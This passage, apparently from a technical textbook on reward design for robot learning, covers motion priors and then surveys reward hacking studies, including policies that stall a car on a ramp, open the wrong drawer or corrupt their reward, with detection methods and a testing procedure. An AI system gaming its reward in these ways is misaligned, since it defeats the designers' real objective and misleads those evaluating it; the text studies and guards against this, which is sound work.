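Demonstrations can also replace the regularisers that describe how a robot should move. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, adapted to the body of the four-legged A1 robot. A discriminator looks at two successive states and learns to output D = 1 if they come from the dog and D = −1 if they come from the robot. The robot's style reward is

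max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²),

which is 1 for a movement that passes for the dog's, 0.75 for an ambiguous one and 0 for one that is clearly the robot's. The complete reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times a task reward for following speed commands. Unlike a reference motion that the robot has to match moment by moment, this only requires a resemblance, so the robot can walk at speeds and around corners that the recordings don't contain.

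In simulation, the team compared this motion prior with the 13 handwritten style terms of Rudin and colleagues and with the task reward alone. The cost of transport is the power used divided by the product of weight and speed, so lower is better.

| Commanded speed | Measure | Motion prior | Handwritten style terms | No style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | actual speed (m/s) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
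| 0.8 m/s | cost of transport | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.6 m/s | actual speed (m/s) | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 1.6 m/s | cost of transport | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

With no style reward, the robot followed commands most accurately, but it moved by vibrating its legs violently against the ground. With the motion prior, it used 20–32% less energy than with the handwritten terms at these two speeds, although its reward had no energy term. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to move efficiently from the dog, including by switching to a faster gait at higher speeds. They also ran the policy on the physical robot.

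The discriminator keeps training on the robot's latest behaviour, so a movement that fools it early on may not fool it later. This partly protects against the problem Tien and colleagues found with rewards learned from old data. But the designer still must set the balance between task and style. *DAMP* (2026), which applies a motion prior to humanoid walking, again adds a weighted task reward to a weighted style reward.

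Researchers have since used motion priors on humanoids that are hard to control, such as the top-heavy one in *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025). *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) teaches a robot to evade moving objects from 90 clips of people dodging. It has four discriminators, for dodging left, right, forwards and backwards, and uses the one for the direction the robot should escape in. A single discriminator could give the maximum score to a natural-looking dodge in the wrong direction.

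Recordings of movement don't include the forces that keep a body upright. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, therefore trained their discriminator on contact forces, momentum and the motion of the centre of mass. The examples came from an optimisation program that calculates walking motions. At the same 80% success rate, their humanoid withstood pushes 17% stronger than a humanoid trained with an ordinary motion prior could, and it recovered in about half the time. People's movements play a smaller part in this version, because the program's objective, which somebody has to write, now determines what good walking looks like.

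## Testing a trained policy for reward hacking

Researchers call the reward used in training the proxy reward and the designer's real objective the true reward. A rising reward curve shows only that the policy is earning more proxy reward. A robot that exploits a faulty reward term produces the same curve as one that is learning the task, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, advises logging task metrics separately from the proxy reward.

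### When a stronger learner does worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated problems: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each faulty reward and scored the policies on the true reward.

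| Fault in the proxy | Number of proxies | True reward fell as networks grew | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | 4 | 1 | too small a penalty on lane changes |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | average speed in place of commute time |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | speed measured only near a merge |

In the clearest case, a car controlled by the policy has to join a highway from a ramp. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes, but the proxy is higher for faster average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the car on the ramp was stuck.

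This change happened abruptly at a certain network size, and three other proxies produced similar jumps. A designer who tested only the small networks would not have seen the problem. Other kinds of capability also mattered. In Riverraid, a proxy that penalized jerky movement too little did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

The proxy and true rewards were usually positively correlated across runs of the trained policies, so a positive correlation doesn't rule out hacking. Whether a policy's behavior counts as hacking also depends on which reward the researcher calls true. In the insulin problem, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment. A later study of the same problem used health as the true reward and cost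 as the proxy.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors measured how differently an unknown policy and a trusted policy of moderate quality acted in the same situations. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five test sets. The detector that did best on the epidemic problem scored 88% there but only 57% on one of the traffic problems.

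*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports better results from automatic detectors on 15 environments, including simulated robots. About 22% of the alarms were false, and the detectors missed about 18% of the cases of reward hacking. Detectors like these can help people choose which runs to watch, but they aren't enough to approve a policy for use.

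### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The 2022 study did not involve robots, but in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a network that estimates the probability of success from camera images and a written instruction. The team took a policy that could sometimes do the task and trained it further, either on Robometer's score or on the simulator's measure of success. They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

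| Reward in further training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on edited images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer, the success rate rose, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer far more often. A designer who tracked only the success rate or Robometer's overall accuracy would have missed this. Robometer scored a success above a failure 85% of the time, mostly because the robot achieved very little in a typical failure, but it scored a success above a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time.

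The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 for all runs together. A simple model of training shows why this matters. If training maximises the score but penalises departures from the starting policy, it multiplies the share of each kind of run by

exp(score / β)

and rescales the shares to add up to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and every run gets the average score for its kind. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to 23%, because both replace low-scoring failures. A fault can therefore spread even if the reward ranks it below success.

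This suggests a check before training:

1. Run the starting policy and label each run as a success, the fault in question or another failure.
2. Score all the runs with the reward.
3. Compare the fault's average score with the average of the runs it could replace. If the fault scores higher, expect training to make it more common.

The prediction was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' comparisons, and they made it in advance for seven of them. In one, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. The check took between 120 and 512 runs, while training a policy once took 5,040. The calculation doesn't require a learned reward, so a designer could use the same method to score recorded runs in which a robot drags a leg. But the check can't reveal a fault that the starting policy never shows.

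To repair the reward, the team moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original place after each simulated run, then rendered the images again and scored the new ones. With this change, an open upper drawer earned no reward. The method requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, but the resulting policy also worked on the real arm.

### Why a proxy is almost never completely safe

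A designer might avoid this testing by finding a proxy that is safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is safe if the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it, because the proxy then creates some ties but never reverses the owner's ranking.

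That safety no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with a probability of 50%, then raises the probability to 60% for the attic and lowers it to 30% for the kitchen. The proxy return rises by 0.1 and the true return falls by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If two reward functions are not hackable over the set of all stationary stochastic policies, either they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy takes the corresponding action. For any other pair of reward functions, some small change in these frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that earn nearly the highest proxy reward doesn't prevent this, because the frequencies can still change slightly in every direction.

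The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. For a finite list of policies, a safe proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward exists under certain conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects these conditions by adding that the action frequencies of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any safe proxy that distinguishes them must rank them as the true reward does.

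The definition is very strict, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to bad behaviour. Raising a robot's torque penalty by 1% usually makes the new reward hackable with respect to the original, but the two may still train equally good policies. The theorem therefore can't help a designer choose between rewards, though it does mean that designers can rarely prove a proxy safe in advance. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating the policy before using it.

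### Comparing with a policy that already works

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking less strictly, relative to a base policy such as an existing controller. A reward is a reasonable proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

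The correlation often breaks down when training leads to situations that were rare before. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, for example. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise

proxy return − λ √χ², with λ = σ √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's.

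Suppose r is 0.8, so λ is 0.6σ, and the base policy spends 1% of its time in some unusual state. The penalty is 0.06σ for a policy that spends 2% of its time there and almost 3σ for one that spends 50%, so the second policy needs a very large gain in proxy reward to offset its penalty.

The table shows the true reward in two of their simulated problems, in thousands, with values closer to zero being better.

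| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Kept close to the base policy's choice of actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Kept close in both situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Limiting only the choice of actions failed for insulin dosing because many slightly smaller doses together moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

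These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer could identify only by measuring the true reward. None of the problems involved controlling a robot's body, and a robot trained from scratch has no useful base policy. If the base policy shuffles, the penalty also discourages walking. If the true reward is the success rate, the definition also fails to count the arm that opened more wrong drawers as hacking, because its success rate rose. A designer who cares about wrong drawers has to include them in the true reward.

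### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

A designer can also test a reward on recorded runs before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this. A person ranks a set of runs, and the reward ranks them by return. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

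where P is the number of pairs that both rank in the same order and Q the number they rank in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Knox's driving reward ranks a policy that crashes on one trip in ten above staying parked. A person would probably reverse that order. Comparing this policy, arriving, staying parked and crashing gives six pairs. The person and the reward agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so the designer should also check which pairs the person and the reward rank differently.

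The ranked runs need to be varied. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from policies partly trained on different rewards. In the food-and-water gridworld, 12 runs gave nearly the same information as 1,200. Eleven practitioners choosing the better of two rewards for that task were right 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. The experiment ranked the runs by the task metric, so it didn't account for the time a human expert would need to rank them or the mistakes the expert might make.

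A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The trained policies landed on the pad in 63% of runs when the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% when they had not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people, respectively. The 20% average and its standard error of 20 points are what would result if one person's reward always led to a landing on the pad and the other four people's never did. Participants who saw the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not.

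A high coefficient applies only to behaviour in the ranked runs. Training may produce behaviour that was missing from them, as it did when the feeding arm moved its spoon behind the person's head.

### A test procedure

No single check is enough, so a designer should combine several, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Log each term.** Record every reward term separately, beside the task metric. If total reward rises and the metric doesn't, start with the term that grew most.
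2. **Watch the policy.** Turn off exploration noise and watch some runs picked at random, then those with the highest reward and those with the worst task metric. Runs with high reward and a poor metric are the likeliest to show a loophole.
3. **Remove terms one at a time.** Retrain without each term and compare task metrics, not total rewards, which are no longer on the same scale. If nothing changes, the term may be unnecessary, or another term may do the same work. Removing both will show which.
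4. **Vary the training.** Use new random seeds, another algorithm, a larger network and longer training. A reward can be overfitted to one algorithm, and some faults appear only in stronger learners.
5. **Vary the environment.** Change the floor, payload, commands and starting positions, and include some conditions that played no part in training.
6. **Move to hardware in stages.** Start with the robot in a harness and its torque limited, then let it stand, walk slowly on a flat floor and finally move at full speed on rough ground. At each stage, compare torques, joint angles and falls with the simulation before going on.

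Removing the reward terms one at a time and retraining is practical when a robot trains quickly. A reward with 14 terms has 15 versions to train, including the full reward. With five seeds each, that takes 75 runs, or 25 hours at 20 minutes per run.

Running one policy many times can't replace training with new seeds. Muslimani and colleagues tested each lunar lander reward on 125 landings, but these came from only five training seeds. The gridworld study used three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten seeds, which meant training 540 agents per reward, more than all but a few robot projects could manage.

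Varying the environment matters because a policy may not find a loophole until late in training. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated arm could corrupt its reward by staying in a certain region. It was very unlikely to discover this through random movements, but consistently learned to do it once a target appeared inside the region. The policy would look sound in any set of tests that never put a target there.

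A small number of hardware trials can give false confidence. A robot that completes 40 trials without falling could still have a fall rate as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Alternating between policies when comparing them, as Luo and colleagues did with most of theirs, helps prevent gradual changes in the robot or the room from favouring one.

### Tests that give the wrong answer

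An evaluation program can have faults of its own. Bora found several in the one used to test the simulated humanoid, including one that made a gentle push look more dangerous than a hard one. The program restarted all the robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them, so every robot was at nearly the same point in its stride when it was pushed. The result depended heavily on that point. A push of 0.5 m/s from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over 50%.

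Testing more robots would have made the results more precise but would not have corrected the error. Bora instead pushed each robot at a random moment within a one-second window, which is longer than a full step cycle. For walking robots, the fall rate then rose steadily with the size of the push, from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 47% at 2.0 m/s. An apparent difference between pushes from the left and right also disappeared.

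Exploration noise caused another error. During training, the humanoid learning to stand on one leg seemed to raise its foot to 61–69% of the target height, but without the noise it didn't lift the foot at all. The noise had shifted the ankle's target angle by about 40 degrees, which tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass. The foot still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. Testing without noise and counting a lift only when the foot carries almost no load prevents this error.

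A summary can also overstate what the test measured. Bora's program reported the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, as if the robot could withstand that push in every direction. The same push in another direction made 38% of the robots fall.

### From symptom to first remedy

The table covers faults from all stages of reward design. Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so each listed remedy is only the first thing to try.

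| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but the task metric falls | A term rewards the wrong thing | Find the term that grew most and watch the runs where it is highest |
| Robot stands still | Penalties are too heavy, or training never found walking | Score a walking gait with the same reward; if it earns more, phase the penalties in, and if less, reduce them |
| Robot throws itself down | Staying up earns negative reward | Add a survival bonus or a large enough penalty for falling |
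| Robot creeps when told to stand | The tracking term is flat near zero error | Penalise the absolute value of speed under a zero command |
| A joint stays at its limit | No term covers that joint | Penalise distance from a rest angle, or command the angle |
| Robot halts at an obstacle | It collects other terms while standing | Reward progress past the obstacle |
| Robot repeats a subtask or never finishes | It can keep collecting a partial reward | Turn the bonus into a difference of potentials |
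| A known fault spreads as success rises | The fault scores above the runs it replaces | Change the reward until the fault scores below them |
| Difficulty rises but the skill is missing | The promotion rule averages away the error | Test the largest error and a physical outcome |
| A constraint's multiplier never stops rising | The limits can't all be met | Relax the limits one at a time |
| Results collapse with a new seed or algorithm | The reward is overfitted to the training settings | Compare rewards across several seeds and settings |
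| A skill appears in training logs but not in playback | Exploration noise produces it | Measure without noise |
| Small pushes look worse than large ones | All pushes come at the same point in the stride | Push at random times |
| Motion is smooth in simulation but jittery on hardware | The smoothness weight is too low for real motors | Raise it and retrain, or adjust it directly if the policy takes weights as an input |
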